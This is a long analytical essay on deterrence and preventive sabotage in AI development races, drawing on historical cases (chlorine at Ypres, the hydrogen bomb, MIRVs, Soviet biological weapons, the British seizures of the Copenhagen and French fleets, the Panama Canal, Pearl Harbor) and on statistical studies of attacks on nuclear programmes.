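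A government that can disable a rival's project might still be unwilling to risk war. Suppose it would lose 100 if the rival achieved dominance, gives the project a 20 per cent chance of achieving it, and thinks sabotage would halve that chance. Sabotage then reduces its expected loss by 10. If sabotage also creates a 5 per cent risk of a war in which the government would lose 150, it adds 7.5 to the expected loss, so the government should act. A government that gives the project only a 10 per cent chance would reduce its expected loss by just 5, so it should do nothing. A developer might therefore go ahead because it thinks its rivals do not take the technology seriously enough to sabotage the project.

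Hendrycks and colleagues hope states can lower the risk of war by using covert methods where possible and placing data centres far from cities. Covert sabotage may provoke less anger, but the developer may mistake it for an ordinary breakdown and miss the warning. A developer that expects sabotage may also blame its rival for a genuine breakdown. Publicising each state's readiness to act would strengthen deterrence, but it would not tell a developer what had caused a particular failure.

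Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high when states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, although they expect this stand-off to slow AI development and require little cooperation. They rate the risk as low under the scenario they prefer, an internationally enforced halt. Both ratings are judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt would fail without verification and the threat of force. They do not expect the stand-off to last for decades, and they think the fear of sabotage would encourage states to accept inspection. A state that refused inspectors would risk an attack on harmless facilities, but admitting them could reveal information that weakens its security.

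## Historical cases: weapons deployed on the expectation of no reply

Overconfidence and distrust can both lead a government to deploy first, so telling them apart requires evidence of what officials thought before they decided. Historians have such evidence for poison gas in 1915, the hydrogen bomb, missiles with several warheads and biological weapons, though it is much better for some than for others.

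### Chlorine at Ypres, 1915

On 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along six kilometres of front near Ypres, Belgium. The wind carried about 150 tonnes of gas into French trenches, and most of the defenders fled. By nightfall the Germans had advanced four kilometres, further than any army had on the Western Front since trench warfare began.

*Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) reports that the Germans believed the Allies could not reply because they produced too few chemicals. Germany had the most advanced chemical industry in the world, so the belief would have been reasonable. But this is a historian's summary written a century later, and the German army's own history of the war, translated in *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (Humphries and Maker, 2007), emphasises other motives. In that account, the chief of the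 general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, wanted to distract attention from the transfer of troops to the Eastern Front and to find out whether gas worked. His headquarters refused to use gas in the main offensive in the east because it seemed too unreliable.

Falkenhayn used gas at Ypres in a diversionary attack, with few reserves to exploit a breakthrough. If he had expected the Allies to copy the weapon within months, he would have had good reason to save the surprise for a decisive attack. His decision is therefore consistent with a belief that the Allies would not reply in kind, but it is equally consistent with a low opinion of gas.

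Other Germans did foresee a reply. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, worried that the Allies would retaliate in kind and that the prevailing westerly winds would favour them. Two days after the attack, the officer Rudolf Binding wrote in his diary that "the entire world will rage about it at first and then imitate us". Mattox quotes this entry in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* alongside the British general Sir Charles Ferguson, who called gas cowardly but argued that Britain would have to use gas too if it could not win otherwise.

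Britain's cabinet approved retaliation within five days, and British troops had basic protection against chlorine within about three weeks. On 25 September, five months after Ypres, the British released chlorine at Loos. The wind was poor, and the gas put over 2,500 of their own men in hospital. But Rupprecht was right that the wind would usually favour the Allies. Of some 220 gas-cloud attacks during the war, the British made 150, the French 20 and the Germans 50.

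German planners had a clearer warning before they introduced mustard gas in July 1917. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led the German gas programme, reportedly advised using it only if Germany could win within a year. He expected the Allies to be making their own by then, and Germany could not produce enough replacement uniforms for contaminated troops. The French began production in July 1918, almost exactly when Haber had expected, and Germany had not won the quick victory that was supposed to justify the risk.

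When the International Red Cross appealed for an end to gas warfare in February 1918, neither side would stop. The Allies were close to matching German production and, according to Jones, did not trust Germany to keep an agreement. This lock-in lasted until the armistice.

Governments found it easier to stop using gas than to give it up. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war, but many governments reserved the right to use it in retaliation. In the Second World War, the main adversaries in Europe stockpiled gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Jones attributes this to the weapon's poor record, and Mattox points to the difficulty of handling it, its dependence on the weather and the protection provided by masks. Fear of retaliation would also have encouraged restraint. Each of these factors reduces the gain from deploying alone, but the absence of gas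 attacks is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The United States decided to build a hydrogen bomb because it expected the Soviet Union to build one too. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had predicted. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful because it would release energy by fusing hydrogen.

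The eight members who attended the October meeting all advised against the effort, but for different reasons. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the weapon. They did not expect American work to deter Soviet work, and they argued that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. On this view, the United States would lose little by holding back alone.

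The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to hold back on the condition that other countries did too. They proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge would not need inspectors inside the Soviet Union, because developing the bomb would require a test that other countries could probably detect. If the Soviet Union broke the pledge, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

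Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, disagreed with both groups. He wrote to President Truman in November that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the weapon. Truman met his three senior advisers for only a few minutes on 31 January 1950. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, expressed doubts. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who attended, later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

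Truman therefore did not commit the fallacy of the last move. He expected the Soviet Union to build the bomb whatever he did, and in the first table a side with that expectation does better by deploying. Soviet evidence suggests that he was probably right. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's Soviet designers, had joined a group working on it in 1948, before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. However, Sakharov was not in Stalin's circle, so this was an informed judgement rather than a report of what Stalin said.

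On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a two-stage nuclear device of about 10 megatons, a type that can be made almost as powerful as its builders want. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of a different design, which drew only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage weapon on 22 November 1955, ending a three-year American lead in that type.

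York, who had also been the first director of California's Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in his 1976 book *The Advisors* that the United States could have waited even if the Soviet Union was certain to proceed. He argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would have protected the country while it caught up with any Soviet hydrogen bomb. If he was right, waiting would have carried little risk, and even a modest chance of Soviet restraint might have been worth testing. A panel of government consultants had considered the same opportunity in 1952. One of its members, the engineer Vannevar Bush, urged the government to postpone the first test and seek an agreement that nobody would test, but the government went ahead.

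Once both countries had working designs, the first test could no longer serve as a tripwire. A ban on tests could slow improvements, but it could not show that either country had given up its bombs, and both still have them.

### Missiles with several warheads, 1968–1975

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968 and began deploying them on land in 1970. American planners wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and partly to cover more targets without building more missiles.

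These planners generally expected the Soviet Union to follow after several years, and some hoped to use the lead in negotiations. Others pointed to Soviet tests of a missile that carried three warheads, although the warheads turned out not to be independently aimed. If the planners made a mistake, it was giving too little weight to what would happen after the lead ended.

The reply mattered because multiple warheads favor whoever strikes first, so each side becomes less safe once both have them. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires its whole force destroys 500 missiles and has none left. With three per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667 and keep 333. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads, so the United States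 had particular reason to worry about a Soviet reply.

Some people in Washington saw the danger before the missile was deployed. Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged a halt to tests in 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic nuclear weapons. The United States began deploying its new missile about two months later.

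The United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning the warheads at the arms talks in Vienna in 1970, but each proposed terms that the other was almost certain to refuse. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union rejected such inspections and offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The American proposal would have stopped Soviet tests after the United States had completed many of its own. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and satellites could not have verified the ban on production. Each side may have been holding out for better terms, as in Fearon's bargaining model, or neither may have wanted a ban enough to make a serious offer.

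The agreement they signed in May 1972 limited the number of missile launchers but not warheads. A treaty signed the same day tightly restricted missile defences, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs, as Drell later complained. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and had started to deploy them by early 1975, four to five years after the United States. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

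His regret does not prove that American restraint would have worked. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to develop the technology anyway, since its large missiles could make good use of it. But the easiest time to find out was before the United States had completed its tests, and it gave up that chance.

Later attempts to reverse the deployment show how lock-in works. The START II treaty of January 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the type most exposed to a first strike, but it never came into force. Russia made its approval depend on the 1972 treaty on missile defences staying in force. It declared itself no longer bound by START II in June 2002, the day after the United States left that treaty.

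The United States nevertheless reduced its own land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014, while Russia continued to deploy missiles with several. This only partly contradicts the claim that neither side in lock-in will withdraw first, because the United States gave up only the part of the deployment that it needed least. It kept multiple warheads on its submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find, and its land-based missiles could still carry extra warheads.

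### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American research to defence, without making either step depend on Soviet restraint. His advisers considered the weapons unpredictable and of little military use to a country with a nuclear arsenal, and they did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop them. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

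In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It then greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation created around 1973. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so other governments had to rely on intelligence and accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

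Of the cases here, this one gives the most support to a government that doubts its rival's promises. The United States held back, and its rival signed an agreement to do the same but cheated for about two decades. If the weapon had been decisive, the United States might have discovered the cheating too late to respond.

The Soviet government's reasons for cheating are less clear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. If their superiors thought the same, fear of a secret American programme may have contributed to the decision. But fear alone would not explain the size of the Soviet effort, and officials who were breaking a treaty had a reason to tell their staff that the Americans were breaking it too.

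Nixon's announcement may also have failed to reassure because the United States was giving up weapons that its own advisers did not value highly, and an aggressive American government might have done the same. Such a government could also have hidden an offensive programme inside its defensive research, since scientists who develop vaccines against a disease work with the organism that causes it.

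Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons may still have been right. The United States did not rebuild them after it learned of the Soviet programme, which suggests that it did not regret the decision. Its nuclear weapons gave it another way to deter an attack. A government can reasonably hold back alone if it does not need the weapon, even when it does not trust its rival's promise.

### Do arms races consist of action and reaction?

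If worst-case planning on each side were the only cause of arms races, as in York's account, restraint by one side would slow the other. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a counterexample, and two groups of critics have disputed York's theory more broadly.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the claim that American officials invariably exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared 51 newly declassified long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviet Union deployed. Most forecasts gave a range, and the table compares the middle and top of the range with the later count.

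| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Average middle forecast as share of actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range land-based missiles | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

These percentages understate the forecasters' errors, because many of the missiles they counted already existed or were under construction. Wohlstetter found that, counting only the additions still to come, the Soviet Union built about three times as many land-based missiles as the middle forecast, and twice as many submarine-launched ones. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as America's. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 long-range missiles at about that time and 570 two years later, and it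 eventually overtook the United States.

Wohlstetter also questioned the theory's logic. Exaggerating a threat can discourage a response by making it look hopeless. McNamara, for example, argued against a large missile defence because the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm it. Underestimating a threat can encourage an ambitious programme that officials would consider futile if they knew what they were facing. Governments also have limited budgets and other aims, so they do not answer every increase with a larger one.

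Wohlstetter's figures refute, at least for those years, the claim that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces. They are weaker evidence against the view that one side's deployments provoke the other's. The 51 forecasts came from one department and concerned the same Soviet build-up, so they are not 51 independent tests. They also begin in 1962, just after the "missile gap", when American officials had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. Wohlstetter pointed out that officials had underestimated shorter-range missiles at the same time, but the overestimate had already helped to justify a large American programme.

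Under Robert McNamara, the US Defense Department repeatedly expected the Soviet Union to stop at a force smaller than America's. This fits the fallacy of the last move rather well, because officials who underestimate how far a rival will go to catch up are likely to overestimate how long their own lead will last.

Whether there appears to have been an arms race also depends on what is measured. Wohlstetter showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s, as had their total destructive power, which is hard to reconcile with an ever-accelerating race. Yet in the first half of the 1970s, while spending was declining, MIRVs let the United States roughly double its number of strategic warheads without adding launchers.

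A more recent challenge comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation that generally supports nuclear modernisation. In *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) accept that the two superpowers influenced each other but deny that the United States led the race. They report finding no empirical evidence that American restraint led others to hold back. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told them that Moscow had not copied the American decision to put single warheads on land-based missiles.

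Brown's remark, taken literally, describes the situation that Truman thought he faced. But Brown was talking about spending, and a government may ignore its rival's total budget while copying a particular weapon. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite, concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, while the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its own defence industry.

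The Soviet Union reciprocated American restraint at least once. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Russia did not complete all of them, and the Soviet Union was collapsing, which gave Gorbachev his own reasons to bring scattered weapons under control. Still, the exchange shows that a rival can quickly reciprocate unilateral restraint when it also wants to withdraw weapons.

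A Pentagon-commissioned history completed in 1981, also quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, found "complex patterns of mutual influence". It rejected both sweeping theories of action and reaction and the idea of an unchanging Soviet plan. The cases above support that conclusion. Britain used chlorine because Germany had used it. The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, and it expanded its biological programme after the United States had stopped. The Soviet Union clearly followed the United States in deploying MIRVs, but it is unclear whether it would have deployed them first if the United States had waited.

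### What chosen cases cannot prove

These four weapons are famous because at least one government went ahead with them. If two rivals considered a weapon and dropped it, they probably left fewer documents and attracted fewer historians. Someone who studied only deployments that drew a reply would conclude that rivals always follow, even if they follow only half the time. The cases can show that overconfidence and distrust both occur, but not which is more common or how often restraint succeeds.

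These cases also cannot show what would have happened after a different decision. York claimed that the United States could safely have delayed the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov claimed that Stalin would have exploited the delay. Both claims are plausible, but neither can be tested because the United States did not delay.

People who know how a decision turned out may remember their doubts as clearer, or their choices as more limited, than they were. Kissinger expressed his regret when Soviet deployment was imminent, and Sakharov wrote about Stalin decades after the event. Documents from the time are better evidence, but they do not always survive. Allied air raids on Potsdam in 1945 destroyed most of the German army's First World War records, according to Humphries and Maker, so historians may never find out what Falkenhayn expected the Allies to do after Ypres.

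## Historical cases and counts: fleets, canals and preventive attacks

A government can try to take or destroy a dangerous weapon instead of matching it. Britain did this in 1807 and 1940 to the fleets of countries it was not fighting, because it feared that a stronger enemy would get them. Both times it offered terms first, so the records show what each side promised and why the other would not rely on those promises.

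### Copenhagen, 1807

Denmark stayed neutral in the wars between Britain and France and profited from them. Danish shipowners took over trade from countries at war, as Rasmussen explains in *When the Fleet was Stolen and the City burned down*. Denmark also had a powerful navy. By 1807 Napoleon had conquered or allied himself with every major power on the European mainland, and according to the National Army Museum, France and Russia were pressing the Danes to pledge their fleet to him. With it he could have shut British merchants out of northern ports.

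Britain sent a diplomat, Francis Jackson, to ask for the Danish fleet as a pledge. According to History Today's *The Bombardment of Copenhagen*, Britain offered to return the ships when its war with France ended and to pay a fee of £100,000. The Danes refused. In mid-August a British army landed on Zealand, the island on which Copenhagen stands, and besieged the city. Three nights of bombardment in early September forced the Danes to surrender the fleet, according to *A Prelude to the British Bombardment of Copenhagen*.

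With a British expedition off their coast, the Danes had little reason to think Britain was bluffing. But Britain could not protect them if they accepted its offer. Napoleon had threatened to invade Holstein, a mainland duchy under the Danish crown, unless they prepared to attack Britain, according to CPH Post's *The Baltic bastion boxed in by Britain's bullying and Bonaparte's belligerence* (2016). British ships could help defend an island but not Holstein's land frontier, where most of the Danish army was already stationed. Even if the Danes trusted Britain to return every ship, they might have lost Holstein by accepting.

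Denmark could offer only a promise to stay neutral. It probably meant to keep that promise, but Napoleon might have forced the Danes to break it. The promise would not have made the fleet any less dangerous to Britain, so Britain insisted on having the ships.

Britain got the ships, but the attack led to war with Denmark and Russia, as *Battle of Copenhagen (1807)* recounts. The attack also made later British assurances harder to believe. "To Copenhagen" came to mean attacking a fleet in harbour without warning, and before 1914 German naval officers feared that Britain would attack their fleet the same way. They had some reason to fear this, since Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, had suggested it to King Edward VII.

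### Mers-el-Kébir, 1940

France signed armistices with Germany and Italy in June 1940. The terms required the French fleet to assemble in ports under German or Italian control and disarm. Germany and Italy declared that they did not intend to use the ships in the war. Admiral François Darlan, the commander of the French navy, ordered his admirals to scuttle their ships if the Germans tried to seize them. On 18 June he told Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, about the order, according to *When Churchill Bombed France*.

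Pound and many other British naval officers believed Darlan, but the Cabinet would not rely on his word. Varley (2024), in *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir*, shows that the official British message to the French navy said Darlan might be in no position to resist a seizure, without questioning his good faith. A British statement in Papers Past's *No Efforts Spared* argued that the only safeguard was the word of Germany and Italy, which had broken their major pledges for years. The National Interest's *When Winston Churchill Bombed France* points out that Germany, instead of storming the ships, might have blackmailed the French government into handing over the fleet or using it against Britain.

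France had also just broken a promise to Britain after a change of government. Churchill told Parliament on 4 July (Hansard, 1940) that the previous French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, had personally promised to send more than 400 captured German pilots to England. After Reynaud fell from power, his successors returned the pilots to Germany. This is an example of what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem.

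On 3 July a British force under Admiral Sir James Somerville arrived off Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base near Oran in French Algeria, where the most important part of the French fleet lay. The Admiralty's restricted account, *Selected Bombardments (Mediterranean), 1940-1941* (1954), records Somerville's terms and what the French commander, Admiral Marcel Gensoul, passed on to his superiors.

| What the French ships could do | Did Britain offer it? | Did Gensoul report it? |
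|---|---|---|
| Join the British and fight on | Yes | Yes, but only in his second message |
| Sail to a British port, with the crews then sent home | Yes | Not as a separate choice |
| Sail to the French West Indies, to disarm there or pass into American care | Yes | No |
| Sink themselves within six hours | Yes | Yes |
| Disarm where they lay, so thoroughly that they would be useless for a year | No, but Somerville could accept it if Gensoul suggested it | Does not apply |

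Gensoul sent the French Admiralty two messages, at 8.45 and 12.30. The first, as quoted in *Battle For France*, reported only a demand that he sink his ships within six hours. The second added the option of joining the British but left out the option of sailing to the West Indies. By the British account, the written terms reached him at about 9.35, so he may have sent the first message before reading them, unless the two navies were keeping different time. The timing would not excuse leaving the West Indies out of the second message, and in 1949 Gensoul told a French parliamentary inquiry that he regretted doing so.

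A full report might not have changed the result. Gensoul told the British that he would break the armistice only if Germany or Italy broke it first. Germany occupied much of France, so his government had reason to fear what Germany would do if the fleet sailed away. Like Denmark in 1807, France faced a stronger power that could punish it for accepting the British terms. According to a bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, the historian Philippe Lasterle examined whether Gensoul could have averted the attack and concluded that Churchill had forced the decision.

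Neither side believed the other. Gensoul at first refused to see the British emissary, Captain Cedric Holland, and when they met that afternoon, Holland thought Gensoul was only then beginning to realise that the British might fire. French ministers did not believe the threat either. But the two men came close to agreement. Darlan's secret orders already allowed the ships to go to the United States in some circumstances, and Gensoul said he would take them there or to Martinique if the enemy threatened them. Holland reported that this was "not quite our proposition". The French were promising to move the ships once the danger appeared, but the British wanted them moved while nobody could stop them.

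Delay made a settlement harder, as it tends to when the threatened force can move. Somerville first meant to open fire at 1.30 and put it off repeatedly, hoping for an answer. But his aircraft had already mined the harbour entrance to keep the French from leaving, which the French navy later called a hostile act committed before the deadline. At 4.46 he received a message from London telling him to settle the matter quickly or face French reinforcements. He opened fire shortly before 6 o'clock. The British sank one battleship, damaged five other ships and killed 1,297 French sailors. The battlecruiser *Strasbourg*, one of the two ships they most wanted to stop, escaped to Toulon in southern France.

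A similar confrontation in Alexandria, Egypt, ended without a shot. Admiral Sir Andrew Cunningham ignored an order from London to make the French reduce their crews at once and kept negotiating with his French counterpart, Admiral René-Émile Godfroy. When Godfroy heard about Mers-el-Kébir, he withdrew his earlier concessions and said he would fight his way out. Cunningham then appealed directly to the French crews, who pressed Godfroy into agreeing to unload his ships' fuel and make the ships unfit for combat. The British no longer had to trust a promise, because they could see the ships had no fuel. This was easier to arrange in Alexandria, where a British fleet shared the harbour, than in a French base where the ships could be refuelled after Somerville left.

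Mediapart's *Churchill envisaged France declaring war UK over Mers el-Kebir* reports that France broke off diplomatic relations and considered declaring war, which Churchill had feared. Varley argues that Churchill's underlying aim was to show the world, above all the United States, that Britain would stop at nothing to win. If so, fear of losing the ships to Germany does not fully explain the attack, which was also a costly signal of resolve. But Churchill praised the peaceful settlement at Alexandria, which suggests that he also cared about the ships themselves.

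### Toulon, 1942, and whether sincerity would have been enough

In November 1942, after Allied troops landed in French North Africa, German and Italian forces occupied the rest of mainland France. On 27 November, German troops entered the Toulon naval base to seize the fleet. The French crews sank more than 70 of their own vessels, including the *Strasbourg*, before the Germans could take them. A few days later, Darlan wrote to Churchill that the sinking proved he had been right all along.

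The scuttling is good but not conclusive evidence that French officers had meant what they said. By November 1942 the crews had lived through two years of German domination and knew that Germany might lose the war, whereas in July 1940 most observers expected Germany to win. An officer who would scuttle his ship in 1942 might have obeyed an order to surrender it in 1940. On the other hand, the French navy kept its ships from Germany even though Mers-el-Kébir had given it a reason to hate Britain.

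Even a sincere French promise could fail if the crews had too little warning or the Germans seized the ships by surprise. Suppose that in 1940 Britain saw a 90 per cent chance that the French would try to keep their promise, and a 90 per cent chance that they would succeed if they tried. The chance of failure was then 19 per cent. Suppose also that losing the fleet to Germany would have done Britain 100 units of harm, and that attacking it did 10, through lives lost and French hostility. An attack was then worthwhile if the chance of failure was above 10 per cent. Certainty that the French were sincere would have lowered that chance only to 10 per cent, at which Britain would have been indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

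These numbers are invented, but they show why Toulon does not settle the argument in Darlan's favour. The result would reverse if the attack were assumed to do more harm to Britain, and Pound had advised on 24 June that the likely British losses made the operation not worth it. Scuttling is also not always final, because salvage crews can raise a ship sunk in shallow water. The Admiralty lists 34 French vessels that passed to Italy between June 1940 and September 1943, including two cruisers. Italian crews had raised both from the harbour at Toulon, but neither returned to service.

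### The Panama Canal, 1977–1978

A threat to destroy a passage is usually hard to believe, but Panama is a partial exception. The United States had controlled the canal and the land beside it since the early 1900s, and in the 1970s it paid Panama only about $2.3 million a year. Many Panamanians' jobs depended on the canal, but their government would have lost much less than the United States if the canal closed.

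In September 1977 President Carter and Panama's ruler, General Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties. In one, the United States promised to transfer the canal to Panama at the end of 1999, and in the other, both countries promised to keep it neutral and open. Panama then had to wait for the American Senate to approve each treaty by a two-thirds majority. The Senate approved both in the spring of 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than the minimum.

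On the evening of the second vote, Torrijos announced that if the Senate had rejected the treaty, his National Guard would have attacked the canal. Later accounts call the plan *Huele a quemado*, roughly "it smells of burning". The novelist Graham Greene, a friend of Torrijos who visited him before and after the treaties, described the method in *Getting to Know the General* (1984). Saboteurs would blow a hole in the Gatun Dam, which holds back the lake that feeds the canal's locks. Engineers could repair the dam quickly, but the lake would need about three years of rain to refill.

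This evidence consists mainly of statements by Torrijos and recollections by people close to him. Torrijos spoke when he no longer had to carry out the threat. Many Panamanians disliked the treaty, which gave him a reason to say he had been ready to fight for it. The accounts make it likely that he and his officers discussed sabotage. They are weaker evidence that he would have ordered it, since American troops were stationed along the canal and would have struck back.

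Torrijos announced his plan only after the vote, so it cannot have persuaded senators. But the general danger of sabotage did affect the bargain. Riots over the American presence had killed more than 20 people in January 1964, and Washington agreed to negotiate a new treaty later that year. In his memoir *Keeping Faith* (1982), Carter wrote that the local American commander thought it would take at least 100,000 soldiers to defend the canal in a hostile country. American officials only had to believe that somebody might destroy the canal if the treaties failed, not that Torrijos would choose to. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance.

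An explicit threat might even have led the Senate to reject the treaties, because opponents there could have called them a surrender to blackmail. The assurance was also unusually strong, because Panama had every reason to protect the canal once it stood to own it. The American concession was meant to prevent sabotage, and it made sabotage unattractive to Panama.

### Japan's decision in 1941

Britain attacked fleets that a third country might capture, whereas Japan attacked the American fleet because America itself was becoming stronger. The political scientist Kai Quek analyses Japan's decision as a commitment problem caused by a shift in power that Japan expected to go against it.

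Congress had voted in July 1940 to expand the US Navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners estimated that their own navy, then about 70 per cent as strong as America's, would fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The decline became more urgent when the United States, which sold Japan most of its oil, cut off supplies after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The navy's oil reserves would last about two years, or less if it had to fight.

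The American government wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. On 20 November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina and advance no further in South-East Asia if the United States restored oil supplies and stopped helping China. American officials doubted the offer, partly because decoded Japanese diplomatic messages set a deadline for the talks and partly because Japanese forces were moving south. Japan also had reason to doubt an American promise to restore the oil, because the United States could cut off supplies again in 1943 or 1944, when Japan would have a much poorer chance in a war. Withdrawing from China would also have weakened Japan in any later dispute, as giving up strategic territory does in Powell's account.

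On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank or damaged eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. The American aircraft carriers were at sea, and the shipyards building the new fleet were out of reach, so the attack delayed the power shift without preventing it. Some Japanese leaders had foreseen this, including Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack and had warned that he could promise success for only six months to a year.

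The power shift explains the timing of the attack better than it explains why Japan thought war worthwhile. A declining side should fight only if war now is better than the peace it expects later, and Japan would probably lose a long war. Its leaders hoped that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union and Britain and that the Americans would then settle. The army also refused to give up what it had fought for in China since 1937, and civilian leaders feared what the army might do if they overruled it. Japan could have obtained oil by accepting the American terms, so the bargain failed partly because its rulers valued China more than an outsider might expect, a preference the model allows for but does not explain.

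### Counting attacks on nuclear programmes

In their statistical study *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every occasion between 1941 and 2000 on which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Their list includes plans that were never carried out, such as American discussions in the early 1960s about striking China's programme, as well as attacks such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

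Fuhrmann and Kreps then compared pairs of countries and found that an attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign-policy interests.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of Fearon's argument, in which a declining side fears any rival that will become stronger, even one with ordinary aims. The United States did not prepare to bomb British or French reactors, although Britain and France also acquired nuclear weapons. The theory can explain this, because allies have little to fight over, and a large change in one ally's chance of winning a war matters little if neither expects to fight. But then the size of a power shift predicts little without knowing what the two countries disagree about.

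The measure depends on which governments open their archives, because governments often keep serious attack plans secret. If democracies release more documents, the count will include more of their plans, which may have been aimed mostly at autocracies.

### Measuring a shift that has not happened yet

The theory concerns how much rivals expected power to shift, so a researcher who measures only how much it did shift will miss the attacks that worked. Suppose ten countries are about to become much stronger, and their rivals attack five of them and stop their growth. Afterwards, only the five that were not attacked have grown, so in the data, growing countries appear safe from attack.

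Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to solve this problem in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). For pairs of countries, they estimated how much relative power was likely to change and tested whether a larger expected change made war more likely. It did, as the commitment-problem theory predicts.

Their result is more relevant to the theory than a count of past changes, but it depends on how well the estimate matches what leaders believed. Broad indicators such as industrial output and military spending can capture a rising economy like America's in 1941, but they may miss a single secret weapon, the kind of shift that matters most for a new technology. A government may also expect its rival to grow for reasons the statistics don't capture, or overlook measured growth.

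### Why preventive wars are rarer than large power shifts

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offered an explanation for the many power shifts that do not end in war. Their argument about causes rests on a mathematical model and a study of the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, rather than another count of cases. They pointed out that most large, rapid power shifts come from a decision to invest in arms, which a rival can try to deter, whereas Fearon's declining side faces a shift that will happen whatever anyone does.

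Suppose a secret weapon would be worth 4 to the country building it, but that country would lose 6 if its rival discovered the programme and attacked. Building is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent. When the rival is almost certain to notice, the country does not build, so the rival has nothing to attack and there is no war. A count of preventive wars therefore misses most cases in which deterrence succeeded this way.

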